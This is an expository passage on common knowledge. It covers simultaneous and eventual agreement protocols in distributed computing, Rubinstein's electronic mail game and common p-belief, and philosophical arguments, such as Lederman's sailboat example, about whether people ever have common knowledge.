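We can check the second result directly. After three crashes in round 1, no more are possible, so round 2 must be clean. In round 2, the survivors tell each other everything they know, including which messages failed to arrive in round 1. They then all know that three crashes were visible in round 1 and that they have the same information about the initial values. This happens in every run with three visible crashes in round 1, so by the induction rule both facts are common knowledge.

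When there are no crashes, the processes have to wait for round 4 because after round 3 there is still a path from a run where every process started with 0 to a run where every process started with 1. Before A's initial value can change without any survivor noticing, the path must reach a run where A crashes in round 1 before sending anything. It gets there by removing A's messages one at a time.

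Suppose the next message to remove is the one from A to B. B would report the loss in round 2, so the path first removes B's round 2 messages one at a time, so that B crashes before sending anything in that round. Before removing B's message to C, the path makes C crash in round 3. It can remove C's round 3 messages directly, because only the receiver of each one notices and can't tell anyone before round 3 ends. After removing the message from A to B, the path restores B's and C's messages and moves on to A's next message.

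This path never needs more than three crashes in the same run, one for each round. After round 4, it would need four, but at most three processes crash. An adversary who wants to delay the decision wastes any crash that becomes visible early, because it leaves fewer crashes for hiding information later.

Moses also describes an easier problem, bivalent agreement, which always takes exactly two rounds. It replaces the fourth requirement with a much weaker one, that the processes decide 0 in at least one run and 1 in at least one other. They can decide 0 if t crashes were visible in round 1, and 1 otherwise. After round 2, it is common knowledge whether t crashes were visible in round 1. This two-round solution refuted a conjecture that every non-trivial simultaneous action takes t + 1 rounds in the worst case.

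If at most one process can crash in each round, however, the waste is always 0, so even bivalent agreement takes t + 1 rounds in every run. A limit on consecutive dirty rounds is more useful. If crashes never occur in more than two rounds in a row, one of the first three rounds must be clean, so the processes can decide after round 3 no matter how large t is.

### Agreement without simultaneity

Many applications do not need all processes to decide in the same round. Without that requirement, the problem is called eventual Byzantine agreement. Moses notes that known protocols for it finish in two rounds when no process crashes, whatever t is, whereas simultaneous agreement takes four rounds when t = 3.

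This is possible with a simple rule. A process decides on the smallest initial value after round 2 if it has heard from every other process in both rounds. Otherwise, it keeps exchanging values and, after round t + 1, decides on the smallest one it knows.

Suppose D hears from everyone in both rounds. Every process was still sending messages in round 2, so none crashed in round 1, and each received all the initial values in that round. D can therefore safely decide. Now suppose A crashes in round 2 after sending its message to D but not to E. E also has all the initial values, but it cannot rule out that A crashed in round 1 before sending its value to F, so E waits. When D decides, it knows that everyone has all the values, but it does not know whether E knows this. D does not need to know, because E will later decide the same value either way.

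Eventual agreement still takes t + 1 rounds in the worst case. Unlike simultaneous agreement, it has no protocol that is optimal in all runs. One protocol can let every process that starts with 0 decide 0 immediately, and another can do the same for processes that start with 1. A protocol as fast as both would have to let all of them decide immediately, and they might disagree. Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses (2014), in *Unbeatable Consensus*, therefore look for unbeatable protocols, meaning that no other protocol is at least as fast in every run and faster in some. They give the first practical ones for processes that crash.

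### When faulty processes keep running

A faulty process may also keep running but lose some of its messages. *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge* (Moses and Tuttle, 1987) extends the approach to such failures and to a large class of simultaneous actions. In one example, some processes may receive a "start" signal from outside, at unpredictable times, and all the nonfaulty processes must then "fire" together. In the optimal protocol, processes exchange all their information in every round and fire as soon as it is common knowledge that some process has received a signal. They can sometimes fire only one round after the first signal.

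These failures require another change to the definition. A process that loses messages may not realise that it is faulty, and a nonfaulty process may not know that it is nonfaulty. When such a nonfaulty process fires, it knows that it is firing but not that a nonfaulty process is firing. Moses and Tuttle therefore define "everyone knows p" to mean that each nonfaulty process knows that *if it is nonfaulty*, then p is true. With this definition, simultaneous action still implies common knowledge.

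Processes must still compute whether a fact is common knowledge. Moses and Tuttle find that how hard this is depends on which messages a faulty process can lose.

| Messages a faulty process can lose | Testing for common knowledge |
|---|---|
| Only those it sends | Possible in polynomial time |
| Only those it should receive | Trivial |
| Both, and the receiver can tell which side was at fault | Possible in polynomial time |
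| Both, and the receiver cannot tell | NP-hard |

In the last case, a missing message from A to B shows that A or B is faulty, but not which. Working out which processes might be faulty requires finding sets of at most t processes that include the sender or the receiver of every missing message. This has the same form as the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

Moses and Tuttle prove that in this case no optimal protocol for any reasonable simultaneous problem can run in polynomial time unless P = NP. Moses later showed in *Optimum Simultaneous Consensus for General Omissions Is Equivalent to an NP Oracle* (2009) that the extra computing power an optimal protocol needs is exactly that of an NP oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question in NP in a single step.

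### Protocols that send less information

If processes send everything they know, each message contains all the earlier ones, so messages grow exponentially even when failures are simple. For crashes, Moses shortens each message to what the sender knows about the initial values and the crashes, without delaying any decision. Alpturer and colleagues ask how soon processes can decide if they send even less. For each way of sending less, they work out when the tests in the knowledge-based program succeed.

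In FloodSet, processes send only initial values. With this information, they can never decide before round t + 1, or round n − 1 if that is earlier, however many crashes there are. Having each process also count the messages it misses, without telling the others, helps little, because a process can then decide early only if it hears from nobody in some round, which means it is the only survivor.

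In Alpturer and colleagues' new protocol, SendWaste, each process sends the initial values it knows and one extra number, its estimate of the waste. After round m, it subtracts m from the number of messages it missed in that round. Its new estimate is the largest of that difference, its previous estimate and the estimates it received. It uses this estimate in place of W in the formula for when to decide.

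SendWaste never decides more than one round later than Dwork and Moses's protocol. For an example of the delay, suppose A, B and C crash in round 1. A's message reaches everyone except D, B's reaches everyone except E, and C's reaches everyone except F. Each survivor misses one message, so its estimate of the waste is 1 − 1 = 0. But together the survivors could identify three crashes, so the waste is actually 2, and Dwork and Moses's protocol decides after round 2. In round 2 of SendWaste, each survivor misses three messages, which raises its estimate to 3 − 2 = 1, so it decides after round 3. In return for the delay, SendWaste's messages do not grow longer with t if a number counts as a single unit, whereas messages in Dwork and Moses's protocol contain sets of crashed processes.

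Van der Meyden asks when the knowledge-based program gives the best protocol for a given exchange of information. If the messages reveal nothing about the processes' actions, then under some further conditions on the failures, the program decides at least as early in every run as any other protocol with the same exchange. If the messages can reveal that a process has decided but not which value it chose, another protocol with the same exchange may decide earlier in some runs, though only if it decides later in others.

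In Van der Meyden's counterexample, faulty processes fail to send some of their messages. Once a process knows that it is faulty, every statement beginning "if I am nonfaulty" is true for it, so it passes the program's test and decides immediately. If deciding changes what it sends, the nonfaulty processes may get less information and have to wait longer than if it had kept behaving as though it were nonfaulty.

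## The electronic mail game and nearly common knowledge

The processes in these protocols follow their programs, but people choose for themselves and will often risk failure if success is worth enough. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) studied a problem like the two generals' in which the players weigh the risk of acting alone against the gain from acting together.

This version keeps the generals and takes its payoffs, which are simpler than Rubinstein's, from Lederman's *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017). A fair coin determines whether the enemy is strong or weak.

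| | Enemy strong | Enemy weak |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | −2 each | 1 each |
| One attacks alone | −2 for the attacker, 0 for the other | −2 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 0 each | 0 each |

Only General A learns whether the enemy is weak. If the enemy is weak, A's computer automatically emails General B's. Each computer replies to every email it receives, and each email has the same small probability ε of getting lost. The exchange ends when an email is lost. Each general then sees how many emails their own computer has sent and decides whether to attack.

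An attacking general gains 1 if the enemy is weak and the other general also attacks, and loses 2 otherwise. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 2/3, so a general doesn't need to be certain of success. Yet if it is common knowledge that both generals maximise their expected payoffs, neither ever attacks, no matter how many emails arrive or how rarely they get lost.

### How caution spreads

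If we number the states by how many emails arrive, they form the same chain as in the coordinated attack problem:

```
strong ──B── 0 ──A── 1 ──B── 2 ──A── 3 ──B── ...
```

Let ε be 1/10. The enemy is strong with probability 0.5, and states 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.05, 0.045, 0.0405 and 0.03645. After state 0, each state is 9/10 as likely as the one before it, because one more email has to get through.

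A general whose last email has gone unanswered cannot tell whether that email or the reply got lost. The email is slightly more likely to have been lost, since the reply could get lost only if the email arrived. If each message is lost with probability 0.1, the probability that the general's email was lost is 1/(1 + 0.9) = 10/19. With a loss probability of ε, it is 1/(2 − ε), which is more than 1/2 however small ε is.

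A never attacks a strong enemy. Each row of the table below depends on the rows above it, and in the last column the attack is assumed to succeed in the more favourable of the two states.

| General | Situation | Why an attack may fail | Probability of this | Most that attacking could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | No email has arrived | The enemy is strong | 10/11 | −19/11 |
| A | The enemy is weak, but no reply has arrived | B has no email, so she stays | 10/19 | −11/19 |
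| B | One email has arrived | A has no reply, so he stays | 10/19 | −11/19 |
| A | One reply has arrived | B has only one email, so she stays | 10/19 | −11/19 |

The same calculation applies to every later row, so by induction neither general ever attacks. This argument holds for every ε only if the loss from a failed attack is at least as large as the gain from a successful one. If the loss were only half the gain, a 1/3 chance of success would be enough, and A would attack without waiting for a reply.

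Rubinstein's own payoffs allow one more equilibrium, in which both players always take the risky action. The emails don't help there either, because the players ignore them. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein's Proof*, work through the cautious equilibrium with a gain of 2, a loss of 4 and a 51% chance of the first situation. At every step, the risky action has an expected payoff below −1.

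Rubinstein found his result hard to believe. Takamiya and Tanaka (2006), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality in the electronic mail game*, quote him asking what you would do if your screen showed 17. If A's screen shows 17, 32 or 33 emails have arrived, and the generals have that many levels of mutual knowledge that the enemy is weak. Rubinstein thought that almost anyone would take the risk at that point, and he suspected that people do not reason by mathematical induction.

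### Following orders

Suppose the generals could commit, before the coin toss, to a joint plan in which A attacks whenever the enemy is weak and B attacks if she receives at least one email. Against a weak enemy, they attack together 90% of the time, and A attacks alone the other 10%. Before the toss, the plan's expected payoff is 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B, while never attacking gives both 0.

In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, Morris and Shin (1996) show that for small enough ε this is the best plan for generals who share one payoff and follow orders. It fails in Rubinstein's game because A decides after the emails stop. If he has received no reply, his probability that B will attack has fallen from 9/10 to 9/19, so he would rather not attack. B can foresee this, so the plan unravels.

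The failure occurs because the generals cannot commit themselves in advance and each would rather the other be the one to attack alone. Suppose instead that a lone attack gives both of them a payoff of −2. If A receives no reply, his expected payoff is now −11/19 from attacking and −18/19 from staying, so he attacks as planned.

Processors that run a fixed program are like generals under orders, and the randomised attack protocols also rely on the parties following their instructions. Morris and Shin therefore expect coordination with high probability to be easier for computers than for people with their own interests.

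### Common p-belief

Even with 33 levels of mutual knowledge, the generals act as they would with none. So the number of levels is a poor measure of how close they are to common knowledge, at least for predicting what they will do. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced a measure that uses probabilities instead. An event is common p-belief if each agent gives it a probability of at least p, each gives a probability of at least p to all of them doing so, and so on without end. With p = 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

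Common p-belief, like common knowledge, has an equivalent definition that avoids the infinite list of conditions. An event is p-evident if, whenever it occurs, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has occurred. An event E is common p-belief at a state exactly when the state belongs to some p-evident event F and, at every state in F, everyone believes E with probability at least p.

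This equivalence requires each level in the list to treat the whole previous level as a single event. Someone who knows each of two facts also knows that both are true, but someone who assigns probability 0.9 to each of two events may assign only 0.8 to both occurring.

To attack together, the generals need common 2/3-belief that the enemy is weak. The proof resembles the proof that a guaranteed attack needs common knowledge. Let F be "the enemy is weak and both generals attack". Whenever F occurs, each general is attacking, so each must give F probability at least 2/3. F is therefore 2/3-evident, and whenever F occurs, the generals have common 2/3-belief that the enemy is weak.

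In the other direction, Morris and Shin show that common 2/3-belief is enough for an equilibrium in which both attack. They also state a general result for games with finitely many players and actions. If anyone who departs alone from a plan does strictly worse when the payoffs are common knowledge, then for some p below 1, the plan remains an equilibrium when the payoffs are only common p-belief.

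The generals never reach common 2/3-belief that the enemy is weak, however many emails they exchange. Suppose an event on the chain does not include "strong", and let k be its lowest-numbered state. One of the generals cannot tell k from the state just before it, which is outside the event and more likely. At k, that general therefore gives the event a probability of at most 9/19. The same argument rules out common p-belief that the enemy is weak for every p above 9/19.

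The enemy's weakness becomes common 9/19-belief as soon as the first email arrives, because "B has received an email" is 9/19-evident. Each later email adds a level of mutual knowledge but does not change this figure. A more reliable network raises the figure, but it always stays below 1/2.

The value 1/2 is important more generally. Even if the enemy is weak 99% of the time and fewer than 1% of emails get lost, the enemy's weakness is never common 1/2-belief. For any p below 1/2, however, a shared prior limits how badly a communication system can do. Morris and Shin report a theorem by Kajii and Morris that an event with probability 1 − δ is then common p-belief with probability at least 1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

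This helps the generals if both lose 2 when only one attacks, since each then needs only a 2/5 chance that the other will attack to be willing to attack himself. If the enemy is weak 99% of the time, its weakness is common 2/5-belief at least 97% of the time, whatever messages the generals use. They then have an equilibrium in which they attack together with high probability.

### Why the replies do harm

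With the original payoffs, the generals can solve their problem by switching off the automatic replies. If A's single email arrives, B knows that the enemy is weak, and A believes with probability 9/10 that the email arrived. So "the email has arrived" is 9/10-evident, and when it is true, it is common 9/10-belief that the enemy is weak. A can attack whenever the enemy is weak, and B can attack if she gets the email. Neither has a reason to depart from this plan, and it works 90% of the time against a weak enemy.

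A still risks attacking alone, but the chance that his email got lost is now only 1/10 when he decides. If B's computer is set to reply automatically and A receives no reply, that chance rises to 10/19. A reply would reassure A, but B cannot be sure that A received it.

Lederman notes that the generals can also attack if the number of emails has a fixed limit, a point that Rubinstein made and Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson later developed. The general who sends the last permitted email gives it a 9/10 chance of arriving, since there is no reply to wait for. This general can attack after sending it, and the other can attack after receiving it. If the exchange stops before the last email is sent, neither attacks, by the same reasoning as before. They attack together against a weak enemy 90% of the time with a limit of one email, but only about 35% of the time with a limit of ten, because all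 ten must arrive.

### Uncertain delays and a choice of meeting place

Morris and Shin also consider generals whose communication has the same kind of uncertain delay that kept R2 and D2 from reaching common knowledge. A sends B one message when he learns that the enemy is weak, and the message arrives either immediately or one second later, with equal probability. Generals following orders could still attack within a second of each other.

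Now suppose each general gains 1 for every second of a joint attack and loses 2 for every second of attacking alone. If B plans to attack when the message arrives, A thinks it equally likely that she will attack at once or in a second's time. He would lose 1/2 on average by attacking during that second, so he waits. In general, A wants to wait one second longer after sending the message than B waits after receiving it. But B cannot tell whether A sent it just now or a second ago, and by similar reasoning she wants to wait as long as A does. No pair of waiting times satisfies both, so neither ever attacks.

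For some choices, no value of p below 1 is enough. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, set in peacetime, the generals meet every weekend in A's town. Its main street runs from an open-air bar at 0 to a restaurant at 1. Both would do best to meet at the bar in dry weather and at the restaurant in wet weather. A can see the weather, but B relies on a forecast that is right 90% of the time. The weather is always common 9/10-belief.

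Each general's loss is the square of the distance between them. Each also prefers the *other* to be near the bar when it is dry and near the restaurant when it is wet, but cannot affect where the other goes. So each goes to the average of the places where the other might be.

Suppose B goes to 0 after a dry forecast and to 1 after a wet one. A's best reply is to go to 0.1 when it is dry and 0.9 when it is wet. B should then go to 0.18 or 0.82, and A to 0.244 or 0.756. Each reply reduces the gap between the two places by a fifth, so a plan is stable only if there is no gap and the generals meet at the same place whatever the weather. This result holds for any forecast that is sometimes wrong.

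Morris and Shin cite a result by Shin and Timothy Williamson that when people choose from a continuous range of actions like this, a convention can depend only on events that are common knowledge whenever they occur. The attack seems to differ because a general who is 90% sure can still attack outright, while one who is 90% sure of the weather moves a tenth of the way towards the other meeting place.

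### Global games

The generals could change their email settings, but people often cannot choose how they get their information. In a global game, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, each player privately observes the payoffs with a small error. Morris and Shin point out that these private observations have the same consequences as the automatic replies.

Suppose each general estimates the enemy's strength through a telescope, and the payoffs from attacking improve gradually as the enemy gets weaker. A general who sees a very strong enemy stays. A general with a slightly lower estimate thinks the other's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is about a 1/2 chance that the other will stay. If that is too risky, this general stays too. The same reasoning applies to each lower estimate, until the enemy looks so weak that attacking is worthwhile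 even with a 1/2 chance that the other stays.

If the enemy's strength were common knowledge, there would often be two equilibria, one in which both generals attack and one in which neither does. The small errors leave only one equilibrium. Economists use this kind of argument to predict when bank runs and arms races will happen.

Rubinstein's result does not depend on every detail of his story either. In a 2001 article, *Faulty Communication*, Stephen Morris found that it also holds with more realistic timing and for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together. It may even hold when the players choose whether to send messages.

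### What people do when they play

Lederman cites several studies of closely related games in which people often take the risk after only a few messages the first time they play. Strzalecki's *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014) describes Colin Camerer's experiment on a variant of the email game. At first, the players coordinated once a certain number of messages had arrived. As they repeated the game, they needed more and more messages, and eventually they could not coordinate at all. Strzalecki adds that people have behaved differently in some similar coordination games. Still, the experiment suggests that an explanation should account for both the early success and its decline.

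Strzalecki's explanation is that people reason only to a limited depth. In such models, a level-0 player does not think about the other player's reasoning. A level-1 player makes the best response to level-0 opponents, and players at each higher level respond to opponents at lower levels.

For example, suppose a level-0 general attacks whenever they know that the enemy is weak. With ε = 1/10, a level-1 General A waits for one reply, because without one, the chance that B got A's email is only 9/19. A level-1 General B attacks after one email. If each general thinks the other is exactly one level below, the number of messages a general needs before attacking keeps growing with their level, and a level-20 General A needs ten replies.

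Suppose instead that at least 70% of generals are at level 0 or 1, and that everyone at a higher level knows the relative numbers of generals at each level below their own. Anyone above level 1 then thinks there is at least a 70% chance that the opponent is at level 0 or 1, which is more than the 2/3 needed to attack. After three emails, A knows that B has an email, and B knows that A has a reply, so generals at every level attack.

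Strzalecki proves that, under a fairly general assumption about people's beliefs, there is some number of messages after which players at every level attack. This holds even if a few players have no limit on their reasoning. Sophisticated players could follow the induction themselves, but they attack because they expect to meet simpler players.

This also fits the decline in Camerer's experiment. A player who has lost by attacking too early may wait for one more message next time, and the other player then has a reason to wait longer too. So experience may have the same effect as extra levels of reasoning. Strzalecki suggests that limited depth of reasoning best describes how people first play a game, and that the standard theory becomes more relevant as they repeat it.

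### Losing count

Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, considers players who do not count the messages exactly. Suppose B counts two emails correctly but thinks of any larger number as "many". The third email is the fifth message to arrive, so "many" covers states 5 and above. A is sure that B has seen "many" in all of these states except 5, where A cannot rule out state 4.

When B sees "many", the probability of state 5 is only 1/10, because in every other case at least one more message has arrived. She can therefore attack, expecting A to attack with probability 9/10. A can attack when he is sure that she has seen "many". Only one of them needs to lose count for this equilibrium to exist, and a smaller ε makes it more reliable.

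Dulleck also describes a related explanation by Binmore and Samuelson, in which sending messages and attending to them reduces a player's payoff. Players who evolve under these conditions can come to take the risk after enough messages.

These accounts fit Rubinstein's intuition about 17 messages, since few people would care whether it was 17 or 18. They seem less convincing for two or three messages, which anyone can count. They also don't explain why coordination should get harder with practice, unless practice also makes people count more carefully.

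### Doubts about the other player's rationality

Lederman explains how the generals can attack without either of them reasoning badly. The induction assumes that they have common certainty of rationality, meaning that both are certain that both maximise their expected payoffs, both are certain of this, and so on. He shows that they can attack if this certainty stops at any finite level.

His example has two possible types of each general, again with ε = 1/10.

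| Type | Attacks after | Beliefs about the other general |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Sending one email | Certainly B1 |
| B1 | Receiving one email | A1 with probability 0.6, A2 with 0.4 |
| A2 | Receiving one reply | B1 with probability 0.6, B2 with 0.4 |
| B2 | Receiving two emails | Certainly A2 |

Only A1 is irrational, because he attacks without a reply although he expects to lose 11/19. This makes it rational for B1 to attack after one email. With probability 0.6 she faces A1 and gains 1. Otherwise she faces A2, who attacks only if he gets her reply, so she loses 11/19 on average. Her expected gain is 0.6 − 0.4 × 11/19 = 7/19.

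Suppose the generals are actually A2 and B2, and three emails arrive. Both are rational and attack, and each is certain that the other is rational. But A2 thinks he may be facing B1, who suspects that his opponent is A1. So the generals have only one level of mutual certainty of rationality. Adding more types gives examples with any finite number of levels.

Takamiya and Tanaka had already shown that, with Rubinstein's original payoffs, rational players can coordinate on the risky action only if they have more levels of mutual knowledge of the payoffs than of their own rationality. Each message adds a level of mutual knowledge of the payoffs, so with enough messages these levels can exceed any finite number of levels of mutual knowledge of rationality. This is impossible if rationality is common knowledge, because common knowledge has infinitely many levels.

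Lederman applies the same idea to the original coordinated attack problem, in which a rational general attacks only if he believes that the other will. If the generals commonly believe that both are rational in this sense, they can attack only if they commonly believe that they will attack. If their belief in each other's rationality stops at any finite level, they can attack without commonly believing that they will. For example, each might take seriously the possibility that the other is a fanatic, or that the other suspects him of being one.

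Lederman argues that rational people can lack common certainty of rationality, because being rational does not require certainty that others are rational, just as it does not require certainty about the laws of physics. He accepts that if the generals did have this common certainty, they could not rationally attack.

This explanation shows how rational people could attack after a few messages, but it does not predict how many messages they will need, because the number depends on the types we put into the model. Models of limited depth make more specific predictions, and Lederman sees their success in experiments as evidence that people lack common certainty of rationality, though he admits it is not conclusive. This evidence weakens the usual reading of the email game as proof that people need common knowledge to coordinate, since the proof applies only to players who already have common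 certainty of rationality.

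## Whether people have common knowledge

If rational people can lack common certainty of one another's rationality, they may lack common knowledge of much else too. According to one old objection, people cannot have any common knowledge, because it would require infinitely many beliefs and a mind is finite. The psycholinguist Herbert Clark, who had described the mutual knowledge paradox with Marshall, wrote in 1996 that common belief "requires an infinitely large mental capacity".

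Lederman's article *Uncommon Knowledge* (2018, not the thesis of the same name) answers with an example. You know that there are not exactly seven unicorns, not exactly eight, and so on for every larger number. You have never thought about most of these facts, but you know them all because you know that there are no unicorns. Sbardolini's *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) adds that people understand the infinitely many natural numbers through a finite rule: 0 is a natural number, and so is the successor of any natural number.

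So an infinite hierarchy doesn't by itself prevent people from having common knowledge. But in the unicorn example a single belief implies all the others, and we still need something finite that implies every level of common knowledge. Lewis looked for it in the situation that people share.

### Lewis's public basis

Lewis's *Convention* defines common knowledge in terms of what people have reason to believe. Someone can have reason to believe a thing without ever thinking of it, so people can have an infinite series of such reasons without thinking infinitely many thoughts. The series comes from a single state of affairs, which Lewis calls a basis.

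In the class waiting for its lecturer, let A be "a student has said in front of everyone that the lecturer will be late", and let p be "the lecturer will be late". A *indicates* p to Ann, who is in the class, if having reason to believe A would thereby give her reason to believe p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a reconstruction of Lewis's account by Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden (2003), which has four conditions:

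1. If A is true, everyone has reason to believe A.
2. A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe A.
3. A indicates p to everyone.
4. If A indicates something to one person, that person has reason to believe that A indicates it to everyone.

Condition 2 makes A public. If the lecturer had texted each student privately, they would all have reason to believe p, but Ann's text would not indicate to her that the others had received one. Under condition 4, Ann can expect her classmates to draw the same conclusions as she does.

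The first level takes one step. Ann has reason to believe A because the student has spoken, and A indicates p to her, so she has reason to believe p. The same is true of everyone else.

For the second level, A indicates to Ann that everyone has reason to believe A. By conditions 3 and 4, she has reason to believe that A indicates p to everyone. So A indicates to her that everyone has reason to believe p. Since she has reason to believe A, she has reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe p.

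The third level repeats the same step. A indicates "everyone has reason to believe p" to each person, so this statement can now take the place of p. A therefore indicates to Ann that everyone has reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe p. She then has reason to believe this too, and we can repeat the step indefinitely.

The derivation works much like the induction rule, with A in place of q. In a model made of states and cells, the component that contains the actual state can serve as the basis.

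However, the reasons Lewis describes do not guarantee knowledge. Peter may have been joking about the lecturer, in which case everyone has reason to believe something false. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge" for this reason. People may also fail to form beliefs they have reason to form. If Ann notices that Ben is daydreaming while the student speaks, she may think that he has reason to believe p but doubt that he believes it.

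### The sailboat

Lederman's own argument against common knowledge concerns two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, on a game show, so it does not depend on people having finite minds. The hosts show them a toy boat with a 100 cm mast and then replace it with another boat. Each player has a button. If the new mast is taller than 100 cm and both players press, each wins $1,000. Otherwise, anyone who presses pays $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall, and the players can clearly see it and each other's faces.

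It is out in the open between Roman and Columba that the mast is taller than 100 cm, which makes this a plain example of what Lederman calls public information. Many theorists hold that ideal reasoners have common knowledge of whatever is public among them, provided it is public that they are ideal. Lederman assumes that this is true of Roman and Columba and derives a contradiction.

Before the game, the hosts announce that both players are ideal reasoners and teach them how eyesight varies. If whatever is public is common knowledge, then Roman and Columba have common knowledge of these three premises:

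- Both players draw all the logical conclusions that the argument needs.
- If the mast looks r cm tall to one player, then for all that player knows, it is r cm tall.
- If the mast looks r cm tall to one player, then for all that player knows, it looks 3% shorter to the other.

Something is true "for all Roman knows" if Roman cannot rule it out. Lederman gets the 3% by supposing that when two heights differ by that much, people correctly pick the taller one 80% of the time, which is close to what experimenters have measured for similar tasks. Someone who is right 80% of the time doesn't know the answer. So for all Roman knows, the mast is 3% shorter than it looks to him and Columba sees its height correctly.

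Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to both players, and write (300,291) for the state in which it looks 300 cm tall to Roman and 291 cm tall to Columba. The third premise gives this path, with heights rounded to the nearest centimetre:

```
(300,300) ──Roman── (300,291) ──Columba── (282,291) ──Roman── (282,274) ──Columba── ...
```

After 37 steps, the mast looks about 97 cm tall to Columba. By the second premise, she cannot rule out that it really is that short, so one more step leads to a state in which the mast is shorter than the toy's. By the distance rule, the players have at most 37 levels of mutual knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, so this fact is not common knowledge even though it is public.

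The sailboat argument is a reachability argument, and its path zigzags like the one through Anne and Bill's consecutive numbers. Lederman states it in terms of what the players know, without using a set of states. Common knowledge of the third premise replaces the graph, because it guarantees that every state on the path is linked to the next. Better eyesight only makes the path longer. If the players could be wrong by just 1%, it would take 110 steps for the mast to look shorter than 100 cm. Lederman describes the argument as an elaboration of the objection from imprecise timing, with heights instead of moments.

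The players may know their own mental states perfectly, unlike Clarisse with her rectangles. Roman can know exactly how the mast looks to him and what he knows about it, because the third premise limits only what he knows about Columba.

Lederman argues that the players don't even have common knowledge that the object in front of them is a sailboat. Width, curvature and colour also look slightly different to different people. By varying all of these at once, Lederman finds a path to a state in which the object looks like a piece of canvas on a wooden pole. In a conversation, a similar path leads from spoken words to animal noises. On another path, Roman looks a little greyer and lumpier at each step, until he looks like a rock and, for all Columba knows, is one. Rocks don't know anything, so the two of them have no common knowledge at all.

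Lederman grants that ordinary people seldom, if ever, have public information about exactly how much their eyesight varies, so the argument does not prove that nobody ever has common knowledge. It does undermine the usual reason for thinking that people have it, that nothing in principle stops two people looking at the same thing from reaching higher and higher levels of the hierarchy.

### A missing link

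The path reaches 97 cm only if every link is there. The philosopher Daniel Immerman (not the computer scientist who worked with Fischer) argues that some links are missing, because people sometimes know how a thing looks to someone else well enough to rule out even a slight difference. He also argues that such cases are common.

For example, suppose the hosts own only boats with masts of 50 cm and 300 cm, and neither player ever misjudges a height by more than a tenth. If the mast looks 275 cm tall to Roman, he knows it is the 300 cm one, so he knows it looks at least 270 cm tall to Columba. The third premise would require him to consider 267 cm possible, so it fails. If all this holds in every state of the model, no path leads from 300 cm to anything below 270 cm, and it is common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

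Real eyesight has no sharp limit of this kind. Immerman's reply therefore seems to depend on whether we can know that a very unlikely error has not occurred. In everyday life we say we can, since otherwise we would know very little. But then some link in the chain must be missing, and it is hard to say which, because the steps are all equally small.

Sbardolini objects that Immerman's reply is not general enough, because Aumann's theorem provides another argument against common knowledge that does not depend on how things look. If whatever is public were common knowledge, ideal reasoners with the same prior could never disagree publicly, yet it seems they could. This argument seems weaker than the sailboat argument, because one can avoid it by denying that rational people must share a prior, whereas it is hard to deny that eyesight varies.

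Replacing knowledge with high probability does not clearly help either. Lederman points out that the main results in favour of common p-belief assume common certainty about other matters, such as the payoffs. If the players can also be commonly certain that their impressions vary, a similar argument shows that they lack common p-belief that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

### Reasons that survive doubt

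In *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, Bozdag and Roy (2025) accept that the height of the mast is not common knowledge in the usual sense. They argue that Lewis's notion explains why it is still public, because people can have reason to believe something even when they can't rule out the alternatives.

Suppose it is public that the players can be wrong by up to 9 cm. Roman has reason to believe that the mast is 300 cm tall, but he cannot rule out 291 cm. He also has reason to believe that if it is 291 cm tall, Columba has reason to believe that it is between 282 cm and 300 cm. To conclude that Columba does have reason to believe this, Roman would need reason to believe that the mast is 291 cm tall, and he has none. The same is true at every lower height. Lederman's path goes all the way down because each step requires only that someone cannot rule out the next state.

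Bozdag and Roy build a model in which some states are more plausible than others. A player knows whatever is true in all the states he or she cannot rule out, but has reason to believe whatever is true in the most plausible of them. If the mast is 300 cm tall, the most plausible state for both players is the one with that height. Both therefore have reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm, reason to believe that the other has reason to believe it, and so on without end. But a path of less plausible states leads to one where the mast is shorter than 100 cm, so the players do not have common knowledge that it is taller.

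This proves that the two claims are consistent, but it doesn't show that Roman and Columba meet Lewis's conditions. Bozdag and Roy assume that the players' view of the stage provides a suitable basis. Their model also makes the true height the most plausible one for both players, even though the mast may look slightly different to each. But Lewis's account seems the best available explanation of what is public about the mast, because under it both players have reasons at every level and neither has to see exactly what the other sees.

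Bozdag and Roy do not want to abandon the usual definition, which they consider useful for studying how players reason about each other in games. They leave it to future work to apply Lewis's account to the generals and the consecutive numbers.

### Coordination without common knowledge

Lederman argues that common knowledge isn't needed to explain why Roman and Columba press their buttons. Roman only needs to know that the mast is tall enough and that Columba will press. He can know from experience that she will, because people tend to do their part when it is obvious what would be best for everyone. For example, people walking towards each other on a street usually avoid a collision, and people passing soup at dinner usually don't drop it.

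Nobody can say exactly how people recognise that a new situation resembles an old one, but Lederman compares this to using an unfamiliar doorknob or stove. One version of the account relies on situations in which people have four levels of mutual knowledge of what would be best. A more realistic version relies only on what they can observe. Each player looks at the boat, checks that the other is looking too, and knows that anyone with normal eyesight would see that the mast is tall enough.

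Even if the players had common knowledge of the height, the payoffs and their rationality, both might still not press their buttons, because each would lose $100 by pressing alone.

This account is consistent with the theorem about the generals' attack, which shows that people need common knowledge if they must never act alone. Roman and Columba can accept a small risk of doing so. A stronger objection is that, on this account, people have to learn from experience which signals to act on, yet they seem to treat public signals as special even in tasks that are new to them. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, contrast people with corals, which evolved to release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon and need no beliefs about each other to do it. People coordinate in countless activities that evolution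 could not have prepared them for, and De Freitas and colleagues presume that they do so by inferring from a public event what others know.

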